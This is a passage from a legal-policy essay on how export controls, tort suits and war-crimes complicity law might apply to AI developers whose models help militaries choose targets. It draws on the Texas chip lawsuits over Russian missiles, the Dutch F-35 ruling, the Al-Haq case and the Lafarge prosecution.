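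But an army that sorts intelligence with an ordinary commercial model may not be using a defence article, and then only the rule on military training is likely to apply to the company's help. In July 2024 the State Department (2024) proposed to revise the definition after looking for activities that give foreigners a critical military or intelligence advantage but that the ITAR does not cover. National Law Review explains that the proposal would add separate entries for intelligence and military assistance to the Munitions List. The law firm ArentFox Schiff objected that the department had not defined "intelligence activities", which could look very different in an age of AI and big data. As of June 2026 the old wording was still in force.

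### American dual-use rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most other American goods, software and technology. Products on its control list need a licence for some destinations. Most others can be exported almost anywhere, unless the buyer or the end use triggers a control.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS added model weights to the list as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and models. Anyone who holds a model's weights can run and retrain the model without its developer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains that the new entry covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than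 10²⁶ computing operations. Officials would refuse licences by default.

The AI Diffusion Rule exempted most exports to 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany and Japan. Israel was not among them, so an American developer would have struggled to send the weights of its best model to the Israeli army. The rule did not cover open-weight models or any closed model less powerful than the best open one.

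The model-weight control never had any practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally ended it on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which deleted the list entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

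Since then, no entry on the Commerce list has covered model weights as such, and a developer has to look mainly at the buyer and the end use. A separate military end-use rule covers nearly all exports to the Russian and Belarusian armed forces, and a narrower set of items for the forces of China and a few other countries. It does not cover Israel, Saudi Arabia or India. Reed Smith (2025) notes that BIS stressed these catch-all controls on the day it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) warned that the accompanying guidance could make some AI-related deals subject to licensing, although it did not change the regulations.

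BIS can also restrict sales to particular buyers. In 2021 it put NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker, on its Entity List after finding that foreign governments had used the company's tools against journalists and activists. American firms then needed a licence to supply it. This is probably the clearest case of an American export control responding to the use of software against foreign civilians, but the measure targets foreign companies, not American ones. A rule extending such restrictions to listed companies' affiliates is suspended until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

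Most customers use leading models over the internet and never receive the weights. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, BIS has long held that a company does not export commercial software by letting foreigners use it remotely on an American server. This holds as long as they cannot download the software and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. A foreign officer could therefore send intelligence files to a model in Virginia and get back a list of buildings without anyone applying for a dual-use licence.

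The November 2026 rule narrows that freedom, but only for some customers. A chip exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 750 advanced chips, based on the White House's 2025 estimate that 26.9 million units equals about 1,700 chips. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers, and those already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social networks, and it does not apply to an allied army that rents a model.

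The government can also act against a single developer. In June 2026 American officials ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended both (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*). By 1 July the Commerce Department had cleared the way for their return (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). The order shows that the government is willing to apply export controls to a hosted model, whatever its general view of remote access. But it only restricted who could use the models and did not limit what customers could do with them.

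### The European Union's dual-use rules

Regulation 2021/821 applies directly in every EU country, though national authorities issue the licences. Its common list of dual-use items has no entry for AI model weights as such, so for most developers the end-use controls matter more.

Article 4's military end-use rule, as quoted in National Law Review's *EU Member States Implement Additional Measures to Regulate Export* (2024), covers unlisted items for a military end use only if the purchasing country or the destination is under an arms embargo. The embargo must come from the EU, the United Nations or the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, so one member state's embargo, such as Spain's on Israel, does not count.

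The definition of military end use is narrow too. It mainly covers building an item into listed military equipment, or using it to develop, produce or maintain such equipment. An integrator that builds a language model into a listed command system for an embargoed army meets that definition, but the army's analysts probably do not if they only use the model to summarise intercepted messages.

Article 4 requires an exporter to notify the authorities if it *knows* of a prohibited use. Member states may extend the licence requirement to exporters that only have grounds to *suspect* one. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026) lists 16 states that had done so by May 2026, including Belgium, where the extension covers only part of the country. France, Germany and the Netherlands had not, so the stricter test does not apply to Mistral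 or Helsing in their home countries.

Article 5 covers cyber-surveillance items, which are specially designed to monitor people covertly by extracting or analysing data from communications systems. If an exporter's own checks show that a buyer intends to use an unlisted item for internal repression, or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, the exporter must tell the authorities, who then decide whether the export needs a licence. Unlike Article 4's military rule, this duty does not depend on an embargo.

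Suppose a European company sells an army a program that mines intercepted phone calls to identify suspected militants. If the company learns that the army bombs people's homes based on the results without further checks, it may well have to report the sale. Neither a general-purpose model nor software that ranks buildings from satellite images would count as a cyber-surveillance item. Ten states, again including part of Belgium, extend Article 5 to exporters with grounds to suspect such use, up from five in October 2024.

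Article 8 covers technical assistance, including training, advice and support by phone or online. Fine-tuning a model for a foreign army would count as technical assistance, but the EU-wide rule applies only if the assistance involves listed items and is for an Article 4 use. It also exempts assistance given in several allied countries, including the United States. By October 2024, Sweden, Italy and Croatia had extended the rule to unlisted items, according to the National Law Review.

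Authorities rarely refuse exports. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) shows that member states authorised dual-use trade worth €77.6 billion in 2024 and refused 487 exports worth €0.2 billion, or about one refusal for every 38 individual licences. General EU authorisations, which involve no individual assessment, accounted for two-thirds of the 133,470 authorisations and notifications. For cyber-surveillance items, where human rights are meant to matter most, states issued 293 licences and 13 refusals, down from 20 refusals the year before. Low refusal numbers do not prove that officials are lax, since companies may not apply for licences they expect to be refused. Enforcement penalties rose from 122 in 2023 to 144 in 2024.

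### The human-rights tests

Arms exports face stricter tests than most dual-use trade. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 binds every EU state and Britain. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and in 2019 President Trump announced that it would not do so.

Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty forbids a state from authorising a transfer if it knows at the time that the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity, grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, attacks directed against civilians or certain other war crimes. If Article 6 does not prohibit the export, Article 7 requires the state to assess whether the recipient could use the arms to commit or facilitate a serious violation of humanitarian or human rights law. The state must consider ways to reduce the danger and refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains, a phrase the treaty does not define.

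The treaty mainly covers large conventional weapons, such as combat aircraft and missiles, and small arms. It also covers ammunition and some parts, but not software as such. A government that has joined the treaty must therefore assess a sale of cruise missiles, but not necessarily a sale of the software that selects their targets.

The EU Common Position on arms exports, adopted in 2008, is better suited to AI. It covers items on the EU's military list, including software specially designed for military command and intelligence systems. Under its second criterion, a member state must refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the recipient might use the item to commit serious violations of humanitarian law, even if the state does not know that this will happen. The criteria also apply to dual-use items that need an export licence when there are serious grounds for believing that the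 end user will be an army or a police force.

Each government applies these criteria itself, and governments reach different decisions about the same buyer. In 2025, Slovenia banned all arms trade with Israel. In August of that year, Germany stopped licensing weapons that Israel could use in Gaza, but it lifted the restriction in November. The criteria are also poorly suited to preventing a mistake like Minab, because officials look for signs of serious violations, such as a record of unlawful attacks that nobody investigated. An army that generally obeys the law but relies on outdated files could pass.

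The United States applies its own arms transfer policy. The Biden administration's 2023 version barred transfers if the recipient would more likely than not use the arms to commit serious violations. In April 2025 the Trump administration returned to its 2018 policy, which bars transfers only if officials have actual knowledge that the recipient will use the arms for atrocities such as deliberate attacks on civilians. That standard would almost never block a sale of software to an ally.

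### Three sales

In the first case, an American developer supplies the American military, as at Minab. There is no foreign customer, so no official assesses how the military will use the product. Exemptions for the government's own use normally cover software that the military takes to a base abroad. The rules may still affect who builds the system, because letting a foreign engineer see controlled technical data counts as an export even inside the United States. A developer working on a listed targeting system may have to get approval for foreign staff or keep them off the project, which protects military secrets but does nothing for civilians where the system is used.

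On BIS's traditional view, a British army headquarters needs no American licence to use an ordinary commercial model on an American server. If the developer builds a targeting system specially for that headquarters, the ITAR apply. However, since September 2024 an exemption has let approved companies and agencies in the United States, Britain and Australia exchange many defence items and services without individual licences. Israel has no such exemption, so the same work for its army would need the State Department's approval.

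The president must also notify Congress of the largest deals with close allies, generally those worth at least $100 million. Congress can vote to block these deals but has never succeeded. In some cases the company sells the system to the US government, which resells it to the ally and handles the export itself. After delivery, US monitoring programmes check mainly for theft and unauthorised resale, not for harm to civilians by the buyer's own forces.

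The third developer publishes its weights. Under the EAR, published software is generally not subject to the regulations, so the developer needs no licence, even if a foreign army downloads the model. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a chatbot for military use on an early version of Meta's Llama model, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. The breach could give Meta a contract claim, but Meta could not recall the copies. The NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecommunications and technology policy, had recommended that the government monitor the risks of open-weight models against set thresholds instead of restricting them immediately.

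A developer that publishes a model is still subject to some export controls. If its engineers help a foreign army build the open model into a listed weapon system, they are probably providing a defence service and need approval. A company also could not lawfully put controlled targeting software online just to avoid the ITAR. But an army with good engineers can adapt an open model itself, and then no one has to apply for approval.

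### Does a licence make a developer more responsible?

Licensing is useful because it makes someone at the company ask who the customer is and what it will do with the product. The application must include the answers, and a false answer can be a crime. The Commission's 2024 guidelines on cyber-surveillance explain step by step how to screen a sale and help exporters assess possible effects on human rights. Governments also demand research that companies would rather not do. For example, cloud hosts now have to trace the ultimate owners of some customers because the US government worries about China. Requiring them to ask a foreign army what it uses their servers for would be a modest extension, though the answer would not reveal particular targets.

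Critics reply that a licence gives the company a reason not to assess the risks itself. In 2019 Amnesty International asked 22 arms companies how they assessed human rights risks. Most did not answer, and several of those that did argued that governments were responsible because they decided on the licences. The EU's due diligence directive partly accepts this argument by leaving out the distribution of licensed exports. The argument is stronger for a tank, which officials understand well, than for a model whose errors even its developer may not be able to predict.

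An export licence alone should not protect a company from a damages claim. *Yearsley* covers work that the government told a contractor to do, and a licence only permits a sale. A company could still cite the licence as evidence that it took reasonable care, or argue that a ruling against the sale would interfere in foreign policy. Whether victims can challenge the licence itself in court is a separate question.

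American and European export licensing rules require a company to describe its product and the end use, but they impose no general duty to report error rates, such as how often a model treats an old file as current. Officials rely on the company, which may know these rates, although the critics are right that the company can also rely too much on officials.

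## Can victims rely on export controls in court?

People harmed by a weapon or a targeting system can try to use export rules in court in two ways. They can sue a company for damages, arguing that its careless sales put the product in the attacker's hands. Or they can sue a government to stop an export licence, which may end the sales but would not compensate them. Courts in Texas, The Hague and London have ruled on such cases since late 2023. None concerned AI, but an AI developer would face the same arguments.

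### Chips in Russian missiles

On 8 July 2024 a Russian cruise missile hit the largest children's hospital in Kyiv. Two months later, in *The U.S. Companies’ Technology Fueling the Russian War Machine*, Blumenthal (2024) opened a US Senate hearing as its chair by saying that the missile could not have worked without technology from Analog Devices, AMD, Intel and Texas Instruments.

On 10 December 2025 dozens of Ukrainians filed five lawsuits in Dallas over that attack and four others, against AMD, Intel, Texas Instruments and Mouser Electronics, a Texan distributor. According to Curriden's *Lawsuits* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that the companies sold chips to middlemen they knew or should have known were supplying Russia. They do not claim that the chips were faulty. Buyers could allegedly place bulk orders online by ticking a box promising that the chips would not go to a sanctioned country.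 Particle.news' *Ukrainians Sue TI, AMD and Intel in Texas Over Chips* lists the claims, all under Texas law, as negligence, gross negligence, negligence per se, wrongful death and survival (a claim that the dead person could have brought). The complaints also accuse the companies of entrusting dangerous things to a known violent actor, a theory more often used against people who lend a car to a drunk driver.

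The plaintiffs say that the companies had plenty of warning from government agencies, forensic investigators and journalists. Belanger (2025) adds in *Ukrainians sue US chip firms for powering Russian drones, missiles* that shareholders had pressed them to track their products better. Some of this is on the public record. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia’s War in Ukraine* (2024), a U.S. Senate staff report, found that four chipmakers, including the three in the Dallas case, had been slow to detect problem sales. That December, Blumenthal (2024) wrote to the commerce secretary about allegations that Texas Instruments had dealt with buyers at Hong Kong addresses "commonly used as fronts".

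The companies deny that they were careless. Intel told Curriden that it had stopped all shipments to Russia and Belarus when the war began and that it requires its distributors to follow American export law. Thompson, testifying to the Senate for Texas Instruments, described automated checks on customers and orders, including one just before shipment, and tens of thousands of manual reviews every quarter.

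Within hours of the filing, the companies moved the cases to federal court, where the judge combined them. The plaintiffs objected at first but dropped their objection in February 2026. Their lawyer, Mikal Watts, said they had learned that the government had told the three chipmakers their practices did not follow export law (Curriden, 2026, *TI, Intel, AMD and Mouser Successfully Move Ukrainian Lawsuits to Federal Court*). Watts would not describe the evidence.

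The companies asked Judge Sidney Fitzwater to dismiss the case. According to the summary of their brief in *TI, Tech Firms Want Ukrainian Lawsuit Dismissed* (Curriden, 2026), they argued that federal export law displaces state tort claims and gives private people no right to sue. They also argued that Texas law does not require companies to protect strangers from other people's crimes, that the complaints did not connect the companies to the attacks, and that some of the claims were filed too late.

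Texas allows two years for such claims. The hospital suit met that deadline, but another concerns a March 2023 drone attack that killed nine people in Rzhyshchiv, south of Kyiv, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukrainians Are Suing American Tech Giants Over Russian Weapons*. The plaintiffs answered that the companies had hidden their conduct until September 2024 and that war pauses the deadline.

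Fitzwater dismissed the case on 1 July 2026 (Curriden 2026, *Judge*). He held that federal law did not preempt the claims, but that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged causation. Under Texas law, they had to show that the companies' conduct was a substantial factor in the injuries and that the harm would not have occurred without it. Neither side seems to have announced an appeal or a new complaint since.

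### From the factory to the wreckage

Tom Melsheimer, who represents Texas Instruments, told the judge in May that the plaintiffs had to show that the chips in the missiles came from the companies being sued "and got there through misconduct". Curriden (2026), in *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*, also reports the objection that the complaints weakened the plaintiffs' own case by describing chips from many other makers.

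A family can sometimes identify a chip's maker, because chips carry a brand, a part number and often a date, and some survive the explosion. Ukraine's military intelligence service runs a public database, War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*, which listed 6,377 components from 214 weapons in November 2026. The plaintiffs allege that investigators found the defendants' parts in the remains of the drones used in the attacks. The companies replied that the plaintiffs had not specified in their complaints which chips were in which weapon.

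It is harder to show how a chip reached Russia. The companies point out that Russia could buy many of these parts legally before the United States tightened its controls in 2022. That argument doesn't work for chips made since then. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) reports that a drone shot down near Kyiv contained American chips dated March 2026. Those chips must have reached Russia after the controls were tightened, but the date doesn't show who sent them or whether the manufacturer ignored warning signs.

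The plaintiffs must also address the possibility that, if Texas Instruments had refused an order, Russia might have bought the same chip from another reseller or used a rival's. Some American courts have eased this problem when nobody can tell whose product caused the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken seek damages from its manufacturers in proportion to market share. The Texas Supreme Court declined to adopt that approach in *Gaulding v. Celotex* (1989), an asbestos case in which the family could not identify who had made a board in their home. The Ukrainians therefore have to tie each company to an attack.

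### Negligence per se

In an ordinary negligence case, a jury decides what a reasonable company would have done. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, the court instead uses a statute as the standard, and breaking it without an excuse counts as careless. Claimants must still prove causation, and usually also that they belong to the class of people the statute protects and suffered the kind of injury it is meant to prevent.

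A Texas case shows that the doctrine can help victims even when someone other than the defendant commits the crime. In *Nixon v. Mr. Property Management* (1985), a man dragged a ten-year-old girl into an empty flat in Dallas and raped her. A city ordinance required owners to keep vacant buildings closed to intruders. The Texas Supreme Court treated deterring crime as one of the ordinance's purposes and let the case against the building's managers continue. The Ukrainians could similarly argue that export controls require companies to keep their products away from people who would use them to do harm.

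The comparison weakens when a court asks whom the rule protects. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American statute on dual-use exports, chiefly serves national security and foreign policy. Its foreign policy aims include protecting human rights, so foreign civilians are not wholly outside its purposes. But that general aim is much less specific than the Dallas ordinance, which concerned buildings that neighbours walked past.

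The companies stress that Congress gave victims of export violations no right to sue. That alone does not defeat a negligence per se claim, because the cause of action comes from state common law and the statute only sets the standard of conduct. Courts are still reluctant to allow damages claims for regulatory offences when the legislature did not provide for them. In *Perry v. S.N.* (1998), parents sued three friends of the couple who ran a day-care centre, alleging that the friends knew about child abuse there and did not report it, which is a crime in Texas. The state's Supreme Court refused to apply negligence per se. It noted that no common-law duty to report existed, that liability could be ruinous for people only peripherally involved in the wrongdoing, and that the failure to report had caused the harm only indirectly. A chipmaker could argue the last two points with some force.

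The House of Lords took a similar view of sanctions in *Lonrho v Shell Petroleum* (1981). Lonrho, which lost business by obeying Britain's oil embargo on Southern Rhodesia, sued Shell and BP for allegedly breaking it. The court held that Parliament had imposed the embargo to bring down an illegal government, not to protect companies like Lonrho, so a breach gave Lonrho no right to damages.

Even without negligence per se, a jury could use export rules as evidence of what careful companies do. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Robert Julian, argued that export law requires companies to know their customers and look for red flags. When Fitzwater then asked how anyone would know what ordinary care was, Julian answered, "Expert testimony and common sense". Official guidance on suspicious buyers would be a more precise answer.

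### Does export law displace tort law?

The companies argued that federal law preempted the claims because only the federal government may regulate exports, so a Texas jury could not punish a company for breaking federal rules. Courts have sometimes struck down state measures that interfere with foreign policy. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Federal Court Enjoins New Jersey Statute Sanctioning Russia* describes how a judge blocked a state law that penalised a supplier because its Japanese parent owned a company in Russia. New Jersey had in effect written its own sanctions, whereas Texas negligence law was not written to target any foreign country, and the plaintiffs were asking for more care in enforcing a federal ban.

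The plaintiffs also relied on the Export Control Reform Act's statement that it does not limit other administrative or judicial remedies for violations. Fitzwater's conclusion that the claims could proceed is consistent with *Hencely*, decided ten weeks earlier, in which the Supreme Court looked for a conflict with a statute or the Constitution before displacing state law. But his decision does not bind other judges.

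The companies' best remaining argument is that officials decide which export violations to pursue and a jury should not second-guess them. YAC News reports that the Commerce Department has fined only six firms, $5.6 million in total, over exports to Russia since January 2025. The plaintiffs would see this as a sign that victims need a remedy of their own, but a company could say it reflects the officials' choices.

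### The Dutch F-35 case

Suits against governments avoid most of these questions because claimants don't have to trace a part to an explosion. The Netherlands hosts a warehouse of American-owned F-35 fighter parts at its Woensdrecht air base, and a 2016 general licence with no end date allowed deliveries to Israel. After the war in Gaza began, the aid group Oxfam Novib, the peace organisation PAX and the Rights Forum sued the Dutch state to stop the deliveries.

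In December 2023 the district court in The Hague rejected the claim, finding that the minister had weighed the risks and had wide discretion. The appeal court reversed that decision on 12 February 2024. It held that the minister had to reassess an open-ended licence when circumstances changed so drastically. It also found a clear risk that Israel would use its F-35s in serious violations of the law of war, which met the European test for refusing an arms licence. The court relied on public evidence such as the scale of the destruction and human rights groups' reports on particular attacks. It held that political and economic reasons could not outweigh such a risk and gave the state seven days to stop the deliveries.

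In July 2024 a judge in The Hague held that the order did not prevent exports of parts to other F-35 countries, such as the United States, even though some of those parts might end up in Israel.

The Dutch Supreme Court ruled on the state's appeal on 3 October 2025. It agreed that the minister had to reassess the F-35 licence, but held that the appeal court should not have made the assessment itself because the law leaves it to the minister. It gave the minister six weeks to reconsider and kept the ban in force until then. If the minister found a clear risk, the exports could not continue. A Dutch court can therefore require a minister to apply the correct legal test, but has much less power to decide the result. In December 2024 and November 2025, Dutch courts also refused a broader claim by ten organisations for a ban on military exports to Israel.

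### Al-Haq in the English courts

British companies make about 15% of each F-35. In September 2024 the British government found a clear risk of serious violations and suspended about 30 of its roughly 350 licences for exports to Israel. It exempted F-35 parts that go into the shared international supply. Ministers said they could not withhold these parts from Israel alone without disrupting the whole fleet and damaging international security.

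Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption. On 30 June 2025 the High Court in London rejected every ground of its claim. The judges said the real question was whether a court could make Britain withdraw from a defence programme with its allies. They called this an "acutely sensitive and political issue", for which ministers answer to Parliament and voters. They also declined to decide whether the exports breached the Geneva Conventions and other treaties, since English courts do not generally enforce treaties that Parliament has not made part of domestic law. Later in 2025 the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal.

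English judges check whether ministers followed a rational process. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled against the government over arms sales to Saudi Arabia because it had not tried to assess whether the Saudi-led coalition had broken the law of war in Yemen. The government then made a new assessment and resumed licensing in 2020. In Al-Haq's case, ministers had already accepted the risk and given reasons for exporting anyway, so their process did not have the same flaw.

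The evidence in Al-Haq's case also shows how little licensing officials may know about targeting. They had examined more than 400 alleged incidents in Gaza and found a possible breach of the rules on attacks in only one. They said they lacked Israel's information about its intended targets and the civilian harm it had expected. The suspension relied mainly on Israel's restrictions on aid and its treatment of detainees.

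American courts are even less receptive. Courthouse News' *Minnesotans can't challenge Israel aid* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal court in Minnesota dismissed a challenge to military aid for Israel because the residents who brought it had not shown a personal injury. A bereaved family abroad might be able to show one, but Congress has exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the statute that ordinarily governs judicial review of federal agencies.

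### Diverted models

Suppose an American developer sells a copy of its model to a trading company with no staff, at an address known for front companies, and the trading company passes it on to the Russian army. American rules require a licence for nearly all exports to that army. If the army used the model to choose a building and killed the people inside, their relatives would have to prove that the developer ignored the warning signs and that the army's copy came from this sale. They would also have to prove that the army used the model for this attack and would not have attacked the building without it.

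Wreckage would not help the relatives trace the model, because the model ran on a computer far from the explosion. Even a copy of its weights might not show which customer it came from, since all copies are identical unless the developer has hidden a different mark in each customer's copy, and further training may erase the mark. The relatives would probably need a defector, a captured server or an intelligence leak. The army could also have downloaded a capable open-weight model for free, which makes the problem of substitutes worse than it is for chips.

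A company may have no more control over a model it has supplied than a chipmaker has over a chip it has sold. At a July 2026 hearing on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Judge Rita Lin saw no evidence that the company could alter or switch off a model it had supplied, according to a Ukrainian news report (Sizov, 2026, *Федеральний суд*).

### Cloud access

Cloud access is easier to trace than shipped chips. The provider normally knows which account used the model, who paid and when, and it may have kept the requests. Unless the service ran on a classified network, a family could demand these records through ordinary discovery and compare them with the time of an attack. An army can hide behind an intermediary's account, as Russia's buyers allegedly did, but the provider can investigate unusual use and close the account. A provider that keeps serving a customer after a credible warning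 is careless for as long as the service continues, whereas a chipmaker cannot take back what it has shipped.

Negligence per se requires a broken rule, and American officials generally do not treat remote use of a model as an export, so a claimant often could not use it. The November 2026 rule on data centres is an exception for some customers tied to China and other embargoed countries, but its purpose is to keep computing power from rivals, not to protect civilians. A claimant could still sue for ordinary negligence and cite the provider's own policies on suspicious customers as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

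A newer lawsuit may show how judges treat technology that supports attacks without being part of the weapon. In *Kovalenko v. Ubiquiti*, filed in New York in 2026, Ukrainian civilians accuse a networking company of supplying equipment that supported Russia's battlefield command network. The equipment was allegedly a key part of Russia's drone campaign, according to TechRadar's *US lawsuit accuses Ubiquiti of 'helping' Russian drones against civilians in Ukraine*. Because a radio link, like a targeting model, operates away from the blast, the plaintiffs will need evidence beyond debris. *Corporate Human Rights Liability in U.S. Courts Over Russia's Drone War*, by the employment law firm Littler, suggests that more technology cases may follow.

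### When the government licensed the export

A licence would change both kinds of case. In a damages suit, a developer that obtained a valid licence and obeyed its conditions has broken no licensing rule, so a negligence per se claim would have no violation to rest on. The family could still claim ordinary negligence, because compliance with a statute does not always prove reasonable care, but the preemption defence would be much stronger. In Dallas the federal government had forbidden the trade, whereas with a licence it would have approved the sale that the family wanted a jury to punish. A company that had concealed its model's known errors from licensing officials would be in a weaker position.

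The family could instead challenge the export licence, and the Dutch case helps most here. Suppose a Dutch integrator had an open-ended licence to supply targeting software to a foreign army, and evidence emerged that the army was using it to bomb homes without checks. The minister would probably have to reassess the licence. An order to stop exports would take effect quickly because the integrator could not lawfully send the next regular software update. The British argument about shared supplies would also be weaker for hosted software, because a provider can usually shut out one army without cutting off the others. The family could not bring this challenge if the service needed no export licence.

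In the Texas litigation, an appeals court ruling on preemption would matter most to AI developers. Fitzwater's finding on causation gives real protection to a developer that hands over its weights, but a claimant with a cloud provider's records might get past it. If the plaintiffs appeal, the companies can raise preemption again. If the appeals court accepts that argument, a family could lose even with logs showing that a provider knowingly kept serving a forbidden customer. If it rejects the argument, as Fitzwater did, juries as well as export officials may one day examine how developers that sell abroad screened their customers.

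## Can companies or executives be prosecuted for complicity?

Prosecutors in many countries can charge an executive with complicity in war crimes, and in some countries they can charge the company too. No court appears to have convicted an executive or a company for supplying software to an army. Criminal complicity is harder to prove than carelessness, because the accused must have known that they were helping with a crime. A criminal case also usually needs a prosecutor or investigating judge willing to pursue it, whereas victims can bring a civil claim themselves.

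### What a prosecutor must prove

Complicity requires a crime that somebody else committed. The prosecutor must prove that the crime happened and that the accused assisted it, but does not have to first convict, or even name, the person who committed it. International tribunals look for help that had a substantial effect on the crime, even if the crime would have happened anyway. Supplying weapons, fuel or information can be enough.

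Courts and treaties differ on what an accomplice must know or intend. Under customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind all states, an accomplice only has to know that their acts help the crime. In *Furundžija* (1998), the Yugoslavia tribunal held that an accomplice need not share the perpetrator's aim. They also need not know exactly which crime will be committed, if they are aware that one of several probably will be and one of them is.

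The same tribunal later made the test much harder to meet for a while. In *Perišić* (2013) it acquitted a Yugoslav general who had supplied the Bosnian Serb army, because he had not specifically directed his help towards its crimes. The judges stressed that the army was fighting a war and that not everything it did was criminal. Seven months later the Special Court for Sierra Leone rejected the specific direction requirement when it upheld Charles Taylor's 50-year sentence for aiding rebels, and in January 2014 the Yugoslavia tribunal dropped it too.

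The Rome Statute is stricter. Article 25(3)(c) covers a person who assists "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, which most lawyers read as requiring more than knowledge. Some argue that judges could infer this purpose from continued supply with full knowledge of the crime, but the International Criminal Court (ICC) has not decided such a case against a commercial supplier. Article 25(3)(d) covers people who contribute to a crime by a group with a common plan, knowing that the group intends to commit it. The court used it in 2014 to convict Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who helped arm the fighters who attacked the village of Bogoro.

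Suppose the chief executive of an integrator learns that an army is using the company's software to find and deliberately bomb homes with no military target inside, and renews the contract because it is profitable. Under customary law the prosecutor has a strong case. Under Article 25(3)(c) the executive can answer that the purpose was revenue, and that the company would have renewed just as readily if the army had bombed only barracks. The prosecutor would then look for evidence that the executive meant to help the attacks, such as a feature the company built specifically to make them easier. Article 25(3)(d) might be the better charge, but only if the commanders had a common plan to attack civilians and the executive knew of it.

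Allied courts dealt with similar defences after the Second World War. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg sentenced Bruno Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, to death for supplying the pesticide Zyklon B to the SS, knowing that the SS was using it to kill people. The court acquitted the firm's technician, who had no influence over the sales. In the IG Farben trial of 1948, American judges convicted 13 of the chemical company's managers, mostly for plunder or forced labour, but cleared the defendants accused over Zyklon B because prosecutors had not proved that they knew what the SS was doing with it. Friedrich Flick, a steel magnate, was sentenced to seven years in prison and Alfried Krupp, the arms maker, to twelve, though Krupp was free by 1951. The defendants in all these trials were individuals, not companies. The Zyklon B cases are the nearest precedent for a general-purpose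 AI model, because the pesticide had a lawful use and the verdicts depended on what each seller knew about the buyer.

### Where the International Criminal Court can act

The ICC can try individuals but not companies. France proposed giving the court jurisdiction over companies during the 1998 Rome Statute negotiations, but the proposal failed, partly because many countries did not hold companies criminally liable under their own law. Executives have no such exemption and cannot claim official immunity.

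The International Criminal Court's jurisdiction generally covers crimes on the territory of its member states and crimes by their nationals. The United States, Iran and Israel are not members, so the Minab strike falls outside the court's territorial jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can refer other situations to the court, but the United States could veto a referral. Iran could file a declaration accepting jurisdiction, but that would also expose its own forces and officials to investigation.

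Because the nationality rule concerns the nationality of the accused, the court could in principle try a British or German executive of an American AI developer for complicity in a strike on Iran. It can try people of any nationality for crimes in Gaza, since it treats Palestine as a member state. Even where it has jurisdiction, the court must leave a case to national courts that are genuinely dealing with it, and it can take only sufficiently grave cases.

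### Which countries can prosecute a company

France, the Netherlands, Belgium, Norway and Britain all allow criminal charges against companies. In France, a company is liable for offences that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf, so a court could convict Mistral itself. German courts can convict only individuals, such as Helsing's managers, but authorities can fine a company up to €10 million over a manager's intentional crime and also confiscate its profits.

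American prosecutors can charge companies with federal crimes, and the War Crimes Act of 1996 applies to "whoever" commits a war crime if the offender or the victim is American. Since 2023 it has also covered foreigners found in the United States. Its murder provision does not apply to collateral damage or to deaths incident to a lawful attack. No company appears to have faced charges under the Act.

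### Lafarge

The French cement maker Lafarge kept a factory running in northern Syria until the Islamic State seized it in September 2014. It had moved its foreign managers to Egypt in 2012, while its Syrian employees kept working at the factory. In 2016, two campaign groups, Sherpa and the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, and 11 former employees filed a complaint. In June 2018 investigating judges charged the company with complicity in crimes against humanity and financing terrorism, among other offences, and ordered it to deposit €30 million ahead of a possible trial, according to TRIAL International's *Lafarge SA, Bruno Lafont and others*. Cossart, Kiefer and colleagues (2022), who work for the two groups, write in *Multinational Lafarge Facing Unprecedented Charges for International Crimes* that no multinational had faced the complicity charge before.

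An appeal court cancelled that charge in 2019 because it found that Lafarge had paid the Islamic State to keep its factory open and did not intend to associate itself with the group's crimes. France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, disagreed in its *Decision* (2021). It held that an accomplice need only know that others are committing or will commit a crime against humanity and that the help makes the crime easier. A commercial motive does not disprove intent, and the same test applies to companies. The judges pointed to payments of about $15.6 million to an intermediary and to suppliers linked to the Islamic State, and to weekly security meetings whose minutes kept Lafarge informed. In January 2024 the court upheld the complicity charge again, according to ECCHR (2025).

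The French test is close to the customary one, so it would suit a case against an AI developer better than the Rome Statute would. However, the judges said that knowingly paying millions to an organisation whose purpose is "purely criminal" was enough for complicity. An air force is not such an organisation, however many crimes its pilots commit, and a software company would rely on that difference much as Perišić did.

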